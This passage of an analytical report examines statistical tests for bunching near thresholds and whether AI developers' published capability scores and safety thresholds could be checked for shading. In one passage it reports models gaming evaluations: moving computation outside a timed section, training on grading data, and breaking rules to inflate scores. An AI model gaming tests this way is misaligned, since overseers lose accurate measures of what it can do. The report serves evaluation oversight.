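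He departed from the rule himself when he tested 35,052 roll calls in the US House of Representatives between 1857 and 2004. The rule gave a bandwidth of 0.114, but he used 0.03 because the larger bandwidth seemed to miss detail close to the 50% line. He found a jump of 0.521 with a standard error of 0.079, which means the density just above 50% was about 1.7 times the density just below. Such a jump can arise without miscounted votes, because representatives can trade votes in advance and bills that are likely to pass narrowly are the ones most likely to reach the floor. For 16,917 popular elections to the House, where coordination among voters is hard, the estimated jump was −0.060 with a standard error of 0.108, which is not significant.

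### What 1,000 observations can detect

McCrary also ran the test on simulated data with no jump to see how often it gave false alarms. He drew 1,000 data sets of 50,000 observations each from a bell curve, then did the same with 1,000 observations per data set. A 5% test should give a false alarm in about 5% of data sets. The table shows his results for the automatic bandwidth and for half of it. The last column, calculated from his standard errors, gives roughly the smallest excess of density on one side of the threshold that the test would detect 80% of the time.

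| Observations | Bandwidth | Average standard error | False alarms | Smallest detectable excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Automatic | 0.035 | 6.3% | 10% |
| 50,000 | Half | 0.049 | 6.0% | 15% |
| 1,000 | Automatic | 0.176 | 5.8% | 64% |
| 1,000 | Half | 0.253 | 4.3% | 103% |

He was pleasantly surprised that the test behaved well in "much smaller samples" of 1,000 observations. The false alarm rate stayed about right, but the test became much less sensitive. With the narrower bandwidth, it would reliably detect nothing smaller than a doubling of the density. The narrower bandwidth did cut the average error in the estimated jump from −0.042 to −0.006, since a straight line fits better over a short distance.

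Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, replace the histogram with the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of observations at or below each value. It rises one step per observation, so computing it doesn't require choosing a bar width. Its slope at any point is the density there, so they fit a smooth curve to the steps on each side of the threshold and compare the two slopes at the threshold.

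Their method still needs a bandwidth, and it does not solve the shortage of data. They tested it on simulated samples of 1,000 observations in which the density above the threshold was half the density below. The bias-corrected versions, which they recommend, detected the jump in only about 35% to 48% of samples. When the density above was 1.5 times the density below, they detected it in 13% to 21%. Versions without the correction detected more jumps, but some also gave too many false alarms. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) describes a data set with a fairly large built-in jump that the recommended procedure missed.

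### From the standard error to a sample size

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, and McCrary's formula gives the number of observations needed to reach it.

If the density is roughly level on each side, *nhf*⁺ is the number of observations within the bandwidth above the threshold, *N*⁺, and *nhf*⁻ is the number below, *N*⁻. The formula then becomes

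*σ*² = 4.8 × (1/*N*⁺ + 1/*N*⁻)

For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the true jump has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. The 1.96 is the cutoff for significance, and the 0.84 leaves room for the estimate to fall short of the truth by chance. If the density on one side is twice the density on the other, |*θ*| = ln 2 = 0.693, so the standard error must be at most 0.693 ÷ 2.80 = 0.247.

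With *m* observations on the sparse side and 2*m* on the dense side, *σ*² is 4.8 × 1.5/*m*, or 7.2/*m*. Setting that equal to 0.247² gives *m* = 118, or about 353 observations in all. The total is 325 if the significance cutoff is instead set with the standard error that would apply if there were no jump. An analyst therefore needs roughly 300 to 350 observations inside the bandwidth to detect a doubling. McCrary's simulations gave a similar result. In his samples of 1,000, about 300 observations lay within the halved bandwidth, and the standard error was 0.253, very close to the 0.247 needed to detect a doubling.

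Much of this sample requirement comes from the factor of 4.8. Comparing the logarithms of the raw counts on each side would give a variance of 1/*N*⁺ + 1/*N*⁻, without the 4.8. Most of the extra variance comes from estimating a slope on each side as well as a height. Including the slopes keeps the test from mistaking a steadily falling density for a jump.

Only observations near the threshold help a density test. Researchers in economics can usually ignore this because their samples are large. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Swartzentruber and Kaizar, 2024) reports that the median regression discontinuity study in a survey of economics journals had 21,561 observations. For smaller studies, it proposes counting only the observations within 0.9 × *s* × *n*^(−1/5) of the threshold, where *s* is roughly the standard deviation and *n* is the number of observations. If 100 scores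 follow a bell curve, about 28 of them count when the threshold is in the middle of the curve, about 17 when it is one standard deviation out, and about 4 when it is two standard deviations out.

### Counting the nearest observations

An analyst with few scores can count observations near the threshold instead of estimating densities. Bugni and Canay (2018), in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics*, take the *q* observations closest to the threshold and count how many fall on each side. If the density doesn't jump at the threshold, each of these observations is about equally likely to fall on either side, so the split should look like *q* tosses of a fair coin. The *p*-value of this binomial test is the chance of a split at least this uneven if there is no jump, which is twice the probability that *q* tosses give no more heads than the smaller of the two counts. They applied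 the test to 6,559 US House elections. Of the 267 closest, 137 fell on the Democratic side of the line, which gives a *p*-value of 0.71.

The test needs at least six observations to reach significance at the two-sided 5% level, and eight at the 1% level. The most lopsided possible result is that all *q* observations fall on the same side. If each is equally likely to fall on either side, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)^*q*, which is 6.25% for five observations and 3.1% for six.

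Six observations are enough to run the test but far too few to rely on it. Suppose the density is twice as high on one side of the threshold, so that each observation has a two-thirds chance of falling there. The test detects the difference only if all six observations fall on the same side. They all fall on the dense side with probability (2/3)⁶, or 64/729, and on the sparse side with probability 1/729, so the test's power is 65/729, or 8.9%. With 20 observations, the power is about 30%.

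A one-sided test, with the direction fixed in advance, is more sensitive, and it suits AI scores because shading would produce an excess below the safety threshold. The usual approximation for the number of observations, where *p* is the true share on the dense side, is

*q* = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5) ]²

For a two-to-one split, *p* is 2/3, and the formula gives (0.823 + 0.397) ÷ 0.167 = 7.3, which squares to about 54. The exact minimum for 80% power is slightly higher, at 58. With 54 observations, the analyst needs at least 34 on the predicted side, which happens about 76% of the time.

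A test needs only eight observations to detect a nine-to-one split. A fair coin gives seven or more heads in eight tosses with probability 9/256, or 3.5%, so seven out of eight is significant at the 5% level. If the true share is 90%, the probability of seven or more is 0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1, or 81%.

Both tests in the table are one-sided at the 5% level with 80% power. The counts are observations in the window for the binomial test and in the bandwidth for the density test.

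| True density ratio | Binomial test | McCrary's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 153 | about 750 |
| 2 to 1 | 54 | about 280 |
| 3 to 1 | 23 | about 130 |
| 9 to 1 | 8 | about 70 |

The last figure for McCrary's test is only a rough guide because it leaves about seven observations on the sparse side, too few for the formula's normal approximation to work well.

In the invented histogram of 256 scores near the start of this report, 60 of the scores affected by shading lay just below the threshold and 20 just above, an obvious three-to-one split. With a tenth as many scores, the same behaviour would leave six below and two above. If each of those eight scores were equally likely to fall on either side, six or more would fall below the threshold 14% of the time.

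### What the simple count assumes

The binomial test needs fewer observations because it assumes the density is nearly level across the whole window. In theory, Bugni and Canay need to assume little more than that the density is continuous on each side of the threshold, whether or not it jumps there, because in a very large sample the *q* nearest observations lie so close to the threshold that any slope is negligible. In a small sample, they may stretch a long way from it. If the density falls steadily across the window, more observations will lie below the threshold than above it even if nobody has shaded anything.

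In their simulations, they drew samples of 1,000 observations from a bell curve with no jump and placed the threshold two standard deviations above the mean, where the curve is low and steep. They ran the test at a 10% level, so it should have given a false alarm in no more than 10% of samples. It gave one in 11.8% of samples when it used the 20 observations nearest the threshold, 84.2% when it used 50, and 99.7% when it used 75. When the threshold was at the peak of the curve, where the density is level, the rate stayed below 7% for all three.

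A milder slope also causes false positives. If 60% of honest scores in the window fall below the threshold, the one-sided test on 54 scores will falsely detect manipulation about 38% of the time.

Bugni and Canay's rule sets a smaller *q* where the curve is steep or low. In samples of 1,000, the average *q* was 147 with the threshold at the peak, but only 13 with the threshold two standard deviations out. At the peak, the rule starts from roughly *n* divided by its natural logarithm, so an analyst with 100 scores would use about 22 of them and would need about 310 scores to use 54. With the threshold anywhere else on the curve, using 54 would require more than 310 scores.

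McCrary's test works better on a steady slope, but a sharp bend near the threshold can make it falsely detect a jump. In another simulation, Bugni and Canay used a smooth curve modelled on taxable incomes, with a narrow spike just to the left of the threshold and no jump. McCrary's test detected a jump in every sample of 1,000, the Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma test in 86%, and the binomial test with the recommended *q* in 15.4%. McCrary's test assumes that the density is smooth enough to have three derivatives everywhere except at the threshold, which an analyst with a few dozen scores cannot check.

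The number of heads can only be a whole number, which also limits the false alarm rates a test can have. Firmin (2026) points out in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* that with 21 observations, an analyst who wants a 5% test has to settle for a false alarm rate of 2.6% or 7.8%. Power therefore rises and falls as observations are added. The one-sided test detects a two-to-one split 81% of the time with 58 observations, but 78% of the time with 59.

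Firmin's remedy is to take the same number of observations on each side of the threshold and compare how far they extend from it. If the nearest ten scores below the threshold extend two points from it and the nearest ten above extend four, the scores below are about twice as dense. These distances vary continuously, so the false alarm rate can be exactly 5% in large samples. Averaged over all window sizes from 2 to 100 observations, his test detects a doubled density only 5.6 percentage points more often than the binomial test. With ten scores on each side, one distance has to be about two and a half times the other for the difference to be significant. Detecting a doubling with 80% power still takes about 65 observations in a two-sided test, compared with about 69 for the binomial test. The method also assumes that the density is nearly level close to the threshold. In Firmin's hardest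 simulation, it gave a false alarm 61.6% of the time with the suggested window.

All of these tests treat the observations as independent, but scores often come in groups. Suppose six developers have nine scores each, for a total of 54, and the side of the threshold a score falls on has a correlation of 0.5 among scores from the same developer. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.5, or 5, so the 54 scores carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

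Scores exactly on the threshold also cause problems. In theory, if a fixed share of observations lands there, both Bugni and Canay's test and Firmin's will always report a jump once the sample is large enough. This is useful when people aim for the threshold, but honest scores can also pile up there if a test has few questions. A score exactly at a safety threshold counts as crossing it, so such a pile would add to the count above and could hide shading below.

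### Why a non-significant result is weak evidence

A test with little power will usually find no bunching, whether or not scores are bunched. Suppose six scores near a threshold split evenly, three on each side. Even with this split, the most reassuring one possible, a 90% confidence interval for the true share below the threshold runs from about 15% to 85%. The density below the threshold could therefore be anything from about a fifth of the density above it to more than five times as high.

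Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, argues that economists and political scientists routinely mistake a non-significant density test for evidence that nobody manipulated the numbers. The test's null hypothesis is that there is no jump, and it is rejected only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. A researcher who hopes to find no manipulation therefore benefits from having little data, and can improve the odds by dropping observations or narrowing the bandwidth. Similarly, a developer that wanted a clean result would benefit from publishing fewer scores, because bunching would be harder to detect.

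His alternative is an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the smallest jump that would matter, then has to show that the real jump is smaller. Fitzgerald used a ratio of 1.5, which allows the density on one side to be up to 50% higher than on the other. On McCrary's logarithmic scale, the limits are −0.405 and +0.405. The researcher has to pass two one-sided tests, one to reject a jump below the lower limit and one to reject a jump above the upper limit. In practice, this means checking that a 90% confidence interval for *θ* lies entirely between the limits.

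McCrary's two House examples show how the method works. For popular elections, the 90% interval runs from −0.238 to +0.118, which corresponds to a density just above the line between 0.79 and 1.12 times the density just below. This range is inside the limits, so the elections pass. Roll calls fail because even the estimate, 0.521, is outside the limits.

Fitzgerald applied the test to 45 thresholds from 36 regression discontinuity studies in three leading political science journals. He could not rule out a 50% jump in density at 44% of them. To bring that failure rate below 5%, a researcher would have to treat a density 4.5 times as high on one side as on the other as practically the same as no jump. The failures were this common even though the median data set had 1,450 observations and the smallest had 134.

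A failed equivalence test does not show manipulation, because a test can also fail when there are too few observations near the line. Fitzgerald's estimate that the average jump was equivalent to 26% does not show manipulation either, because he averaged the sizes of the jumps without their signs. Chance makes estimated jumps differ from zero, so this average would be above zero even if every true jump were zero.

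The ordinary test can miss a large jump or flag a trivial one. In a 2025 presentation, Fitzgerald reported that 26.6% of the estimates were not significant but could not be shown to be small either, while 17.7% were significant but demonstrably small. The second error mostly affects very large data sets, where even a trivial jump is significant.

Equivalence tests need even more data than ordinary ones. Suppose there is no jump, and an analyst wants an 80% chance of showing that the density ratio is below 1.5. The standard error must then be at most 0.405 ÷ 2.93 = 0.139, which takes about 1,000 observations inside the bandwidth by McCrary's formula. Showing only that the ratio is below 2 takes about 340. An analyst who assumes a level density and simply counts observations would need about 210 and 70, respectively.

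The limit of 1.5 is a judgement, and a researcher who picks the limit after seeing the data can make almost any result pass. Fitzgerald suggests asking other experts in advance what size of jump they would consider negligible. His 2025 version also handles data that come in groups, by repeatedly redrawing whole groups at random to see how much the estimated jump varies. This better accounts for how little grouped data can show, but it doesn't make up for having too few observations.

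## Which thresholds and scores do AI developers publish?

A bunching test needs scores with a numerical threshold, preferably one the developer fixed before seeing the result. Most safety frameworks contain no numerical thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 system cards come closest to providing the necessary data, but in February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that gives the numbers much less weight.

### Thresholds without numbers

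OpenAI publishes many test scores, but the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework are descriptions of abilities. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) also describes critical levels of ability, in weapons development, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts from catastrophic outcomes and bases its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. Neither document contains a test score that an analyst could use as a cutoff.

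Google DeepMind comes closer to publishing evaluation thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* has "alert thresholds", which a model should reach some time before it reaches a dangerous level of ability, so that the company has time to respond. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, then tested the model further and concluded that it had not reached the dangerous level. Alert thresholds are effectively evaluation thresholds, but the framework gives no scores for them, so outsiders can learn whether a model has reached one but not how far the model is from it.

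xAI did publish numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), it said it would release a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a public honesty test called MASK. Those lines are fixed in advance and easy to check. They measure what a model is willing to do, however, so an analyst would have to keep xAI's results apart from capability scores.

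In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, compared models from several companies against yellow lines for early warning and red lines for risks it considers intolerable. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red line. Results like these could serve as a comparison group, because the laboratory had little reason to adjust the scores of other companies' models.

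### What one record contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, includes a test with both a threshold and a score, the information an analyst would want for every test. It uses 45 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, each of which would probably take an engineer more than an hour to fix. The threshold is a pass rate above 50%, averaged over 10 trials, and Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45. Anthropic chose this threshold because its policy tied a certain standard of security to a model that could reliably do most tasks that take a junior engineer two to eight hours.

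The table has the main entries of this kind from the same card. For the biological tests it gives only thresholds and results.

| Test | Threshold | Result | How attempts were combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs (45) | Over 50% solved | 21 of 45 | Average of 10 trials |
| AI research tasks, suite 2 | 0.6 | 0.604 | Weighted average over tasks |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 252× | Best; the mean also crossed |
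| Speeding up model training | 4× | 16.5× | Average |
| Improving a weaker model's play | 0.9 | 0.975 | Best; the mean did not cross |
| Training a simulated robot | 12 | 19.5 | Best; the median also crossed |
| Forecasting, hard version | Error below 5.3 | 5.71 | Best |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 69.4% | One figure given |
| Virology questions | 22.1% (expert average) | 47.7% | Mean |
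| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 84.5% | Best of five |
| Virology protocol trial | Over 2× the control group's score, or under 4.5 critical errors | 1.97×; 5.8 errors | Average over participants |
| Staff survey | Half the staff, or a median 3× productivity gain | 0 of 18; median 2× | 18 people |

The card gives roughly 30 pairs of a score and a threshold if every sub-task is counted separately, and in a few pairs the two numbers are very close. The units vary from pair to pair, and for some measures (forecasting error, critical errors) a lower figure means a more capable model.

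The last column matters as much as the others because the choice of which score to report can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. When the model had to write software that helps a weaker model do better in a text-based game, its best attempt scored 0.975, above the 0.9 threshold, but its average attempt stayed below it. Either score could honestly be reported. Anthropic usually reported the best attempt on these tests, which raises scores and makes a model look more dangerous. For most of the biology tests, it also took the highest score from any snapshot, meaning any version of the model saved during training, including versions without safety training that would not refuse the questions.

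Six months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 presented results from the final released model unless it stated otherwise, although the company's decision-makers received a report with the highest scores from every snapshot. A dataset that included both cards would mix two kinds of score.

Published figures also contain mistakes. The Opus 4.5 card reports that the model's 0.845 on the first long virology task exceeded the previous model's 0.89, although 0.845 is lower. The same card gives an average of 5.8 critical errors for participants using Opus 4.5 in the protocol trial, while a card Anthropic published in 2026 gives 5.6. Anthropic also had to rerun tests on Claude Opus 4.6 after finding a bug that had limited how much text the model could work with. None of these errors changed a decision, but a correction of a few tenths could move a score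 across its threshold.

Many results have no threshold. Anthropic's policy set none for cyber capabilities because the company was unsure whether a single cyberattack could do enough damage to count as catastrophic. It still published cyber scores, with Opus 4.5 solving an average of 82% of a set of security challenges on the first try, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a set of unusual biology questions, the model scored 0.524, compared with 14% for biology PhDs on a subset, but Anthropic thought it unclear what the passing score should be. It did not publish results on nuclear risks, which it studies with the US government. A dataset from these cards would therefore cover almost only biology and AI research.

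### Which lines came first?

A threshold that a developer chooses after seeing the score is no use for a bunching test, because the developer can place it above the score. Outsiders set some of Anthropic's thresholds. The 22.1% threshold for virology questions is the average score of human experts when SecureBio, which wrote the test, gave it to them. Anthropic called its AI research thresholds "pre-defined", and an outsider can partly check this because the same tests recur from card to card.

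Other thresholds were less firm. The staff survey was new, and Anthropic expected both the survey and its thresholds to change. For the second suite of research tasks, Anthropic called the boundary between weak and strong performance subjective, and set the 0.6 threshold conservatively so that any score below it would rule out the capability.

Anthropic changed the threshold for the protocol trial between 2025 and 2026. In the trial, PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol, some with the model's help and some with only the internet, and graders looked for up to 18 critical errors. In 2025, Anthropic pre-registered two signals of concern: a score more than double the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors among people using the model. In 2026, it tested a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and counted a result as notable only if the average was below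 1.8 errors. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have been a signal of concern under the 2025 threshold but was not notable under the 2026 one.

Mythos Preview crossed the 2025 threshold but was far from crossing the 2026 one. Anthropic had defensible reasons for the change. It had described the original thresholds as highly conservative, since one critical error is enough to ruin a protocol, and had warned that it might update them. It also moved the trial from its higher tier of biological risk to the lower one, but it applied the lower tier's safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway, so it did not avoid those safeguards by changing the threshold. Still, an analyst would have to decide which threshold to use for this record, and that choice determines which side of the threshold the record falls on and how far away it is.

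### How the automated tests ran out

Anthropic ran some hard "rule-in" tests, where a high score suggests that the model may have a capability. Most of its tests were "rule-out" tests, where crossing the threshold means only that the test can't rule the capability out.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, a stricter tier of security and misuse safeguards. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for them, but it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, so it applied them as a precaution. A developer shading its scores to stay below a threshold would instead try to avoid the added safeguards.

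By November, Opus 4.5 had crossed the thresholds on most of the first suite of AI research tasks, and Anthropic judged them "saturated or close to saturated". The company's threshold defined in words, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The tests covered tasks that take a few hours and have a clear right answer. None measured whether a model could stay on course for weeks, ask colleagues for help and notice when a plan is failing, as a junior researcher must. Anthropic expected that models would soon solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can do, but still fall short on the longer work.

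Anthropic therefore recruited 18 of its own staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, and each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research. Before making its decision, Anthropic specified that it would rule out the capability if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None of the 18 believed the model could completely replace a junior researcher, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with serious caveats. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or twofold, and the mean was 220%.

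The survey has a number and a threshold, so in principle it could be included in a dataset, but the threshold is lenient. Even if eight of the 18 participants had believed that the model fully automated a junior researcher's job, the survey would still have counted towards ruling that out. The participants also work for the company whose release depends on the answer. However, they are better judges of the job than any benchmark, and a unanimous "no" from heavy users is more informative than another score near a threshold.

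Crossing this threshold also required only modest extra work. AI R&D-4 required the security standard that Anthropic already had in place, plus a written case that the model was unlikely to cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic strongly believed it could write one for Opus 4.5. It then committed to produce such a report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid "difficult calls about edge cases" near the threshold. When a developer does the extra work whether or not a model crosses the threshold, most of the notch disappears, and the developer has much less reason to shade its scores.

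Staff judgement played a larger role in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic later disclosed that answers had become less alarming after it discussed them with participants. Some participants may have misread the question, but a company that asks for clarification only when an answer is alarming introduces the same bias as a test team that reruns only the tests that score above its threshold.

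Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, but published them unchanged.

Anthropic kept the old tests in the card only for comparison, and noted beneath the results that it had not used them for its decision. Mythos Preview sped up model training by 52×, against a threshold of 4×. On the second research suite, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 0.604, 0.612 and 0.65, all above the 0.6 threshold. Of the listed tests, only the compiler test had a score below its threshold, at 77.2% against 90%.

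The code-optimisation result illustrates the effect of elicitation. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190× speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts it to continue, and 427× with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic equates 200× with eight hours of expert work and 300× with 40 hours, so the choice of scaffold determined whether the model scored below the lower mark or above the higher one. Anthropic published both figures, but an analyst who had only one could not have inferred the other.

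Testers also had to decide which attempts to count. In the training test, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting test, it found the grading data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded attempts like these and had people check every top score. For Opus 4.5, it had dropped two versions of the code-optimisation test because repeatedly prompting models to do better often led them to break the rules and earn inflated scores. Removing scores earned by cheating is correct, but it also lowers the published figure, so outsiders have to trust the testers' judgement about what counts as cheating.

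Anthropic also left out of the Mythos Preview card the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated, and research tasks with a fixed maximum score, which no longer distinguished one model from the next. These omissions remove only results above a threshold. Most of the missing scores would have been too far above it to fall within a bunching test's window, but even without dishonesty, a dataset compiled from the cards becomes lopsided as models improve.

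Testers outside the company had the same problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but had too few hard tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also "getting harder to measure".

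### What replaced the numbers

Anthropic says its earlier policies required it to decide which safety level applied to every model, so its cards emphasised whether a test could rule a capability in or out. Under version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, it still has to address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it uses "rule-in" and "rule-out" less and puts more effort into an overall assessment of risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports. In the card for Mythos Preview, the first to follow the new policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments of capability increasingly depend on subjective judgement, with fewer results that are easy to interpret.

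Anthropic's new threshold for AI research contains a number. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. To look for a speed-up, Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one index of ability, fitted a line to its best models over time, and divided the recent slope by the earlier slope. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the two periods.

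A ratio of 2 is within that range, so under a simple numerical rule the result would have depended on the choice of dividing date. Anthropic instead used the index only to decide whether to investigate further, then argued that AI had not caused the speed-up. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the researchers involved, who credited the advances to human work. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It added that the slope reflects help from earlier models and does not measure what Mythos Preview itself will contribute.

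Anthropic's interpretation of productivity estimates changed in a similar way. Technical staff estimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold (geometric mean). The 2025 survey's rule-out threshold had been a median of threefold. The newer figure is above that threshold, though it is a different statistic and the people surveyed may have differed. Anthropic responded that speeding up individuals does not speed up research proportionally, partly because experiments also need computing power. That argument is reasonable, but it would have applied equally to the threefold threshold when Anthropic set it.

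Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer concluded from conversations with staff and from watching the work that the model was not close to replacing researchers. To support this, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures, including a session in which a user found four factual errors in a tutorial it had written.

The biology section still gives numerical thresholds, called "benchmarks of notable capability". In one exercise, over a dozen experts rated how much Mythos Preview would help someone cause a catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, the minimum that counted as a meaningful signal for the lower risk tier. A signal for the higher tier required at least a third of the experts to give a 4, and none did. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the long virology tasks, above the 0.80 benchmark, and 0.574 on the virology questions, above the experts' 0.221. These records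 are usable because they include both a threshold and a score, but crossing a threshold no longer has a clear consequence. Anthropic considered it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the lower tier and applied that tier's safeguards regardless.

Later cards rely on comparison and description. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the AI research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This comparison works only if someone has assessed Mythos 5 in another way. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the model was far from doing so and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that AI could account for.

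Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November along with Claude Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel. He thought most of the decisions were good and agreed that the model had not reached the higher biological tier, but he wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. An analyst can record both figures but has no threshold to compare them with.

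Outside reviews do not fill that gap. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days, and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help competitors.

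In that assessment, by Mowshowitz's account, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said it had not crossed the automated-research threshold, for which the company gives a doubling as an example. METR had separately thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision, but METR's estimate does not settle the dispute because the true factor could be below or above 2.

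## Can these scores be pooled, and what does a test on them show?

A bunching test needs dozens of scores near a threshold, but most dangerous-capability tests with a published threshold have only a handful of scores in total. An analyst would therefore have to combine scores from very different tests, such as a speed-up in training a model and a mark on virology questions. Researchers have combined data from different thresholds in studies of company loans and of bias in published research, and the problems they encountered also affect AI scores.

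### Loan covenants

A covenant is a condition in a loan contract, such as a requirement that a company's debt stay below four times its annual earnings. If the company breaches the covenant, the bank can demand early repayment, and banks often use this threat to tighten credit (Adler 2021, *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment*). Companies therefore have a reason to stay just inside the limit.

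Each loan has its own limit, so a histogram of debt ratios would have no single threshold to test. Researchers instead measure slack, the distance between a company's ratio and its limit, which puts the threshold at zero for every company. A company with a ratio of 3.8 and a limit of 4 has slack of 0.2, and so does a company with a ratio of 2.8 and a limit of 3.

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, measured slack this way using Dealscan, a large database of private loans. Earlier researchers had roughly estimated how close a company was to a breach from its overall level of debt, which Dichev and Skinner found to be a noisy measure. With the better measure, they found clear support for the idea that managers make choices to avoid breaches. They also found that lenders set covenants tightly, as "trip wires", and that breaches were fairly common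 and did not necessarily mean that a company was in distress. Tight covenants help researchers because they leave many companies close to the limit.

Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study with different histogram bar widths, slack calculations and statistical tests. The finding generally held, though it was sensitive to bar width, and it also held for 2000 to 2019. It did not hold for the most common covenant, which limits debt relative to EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). A pooled histogram can therefore show bunching even if one of its largest groups has none.

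The evidence on that covenant is mixed. Adler plotted distance to the limit for the same type of covenant and found relatively many companies just inside it and few just outside. He studied one type at a time to avoid the complications of comparing them. He also found that companies borrow and invest less as they approach the limit. For the median listed US company, a 25% fall in earnings led to a 15% cut in investment. The effect was weaker among companies likely to manipulate their accounts, which suggests that creative accounting and real cutbacks are alternative ways of staying within the limit.

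Errors in the data can also hide a cluster. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) compares slack estimated from commercial databases with the true slack that companies disclosed in their filings, for 18,217 covenants. The estimates were poor because contracts define earnings in their own ways and lenders often change the limits during the life of a loan. Nearly 96% of the estimated breaches were not breaches. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma's density test found bunching in the true slack but not in the estimated slack. If the error in a company's figure or its limit is larger than the distance the company moved to avoid a breach, the estimate can easily put the company on the wrong side of the limit.

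AI scores have one advantage over the database estimates, because a developer that publishes a threshold usually publishes it beside the score, in the same units. But there are far fewer AI scores.

### Just above and just below 1.96

Researchers who study publication bias can combine results from thousands of unrelated studies because most studies report an estimate and its standard error. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a *z* statistic, which puts a study of wages and a study of school meals on the same scale. In both, a *z* beyond 1.96 counts as significant. If researchers adjust their analyses until a result is significant (known as *p*-hacking), or if journals reject insignificant results, there will be too few *z* statistics just below 1.96 and too many just above it. A caliper test counts the statistics in a narrow band on each side of 1.96.

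*Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) examined more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals and found that the extent of *p*-hacking and publication bias varied greatly with the research method. The problem was worst in studies using instrumental variables, which estimate a cause's effect by using an outside factor that changes the cause but has no other influence on the outcome. It also appeared, to a lesser extent, in difference-in-differences studies, which compare how two groups change over time when a policy affects only one of them. The paper found no evidence that the five most prestigious journals were different or that asking authors for revisions helped.

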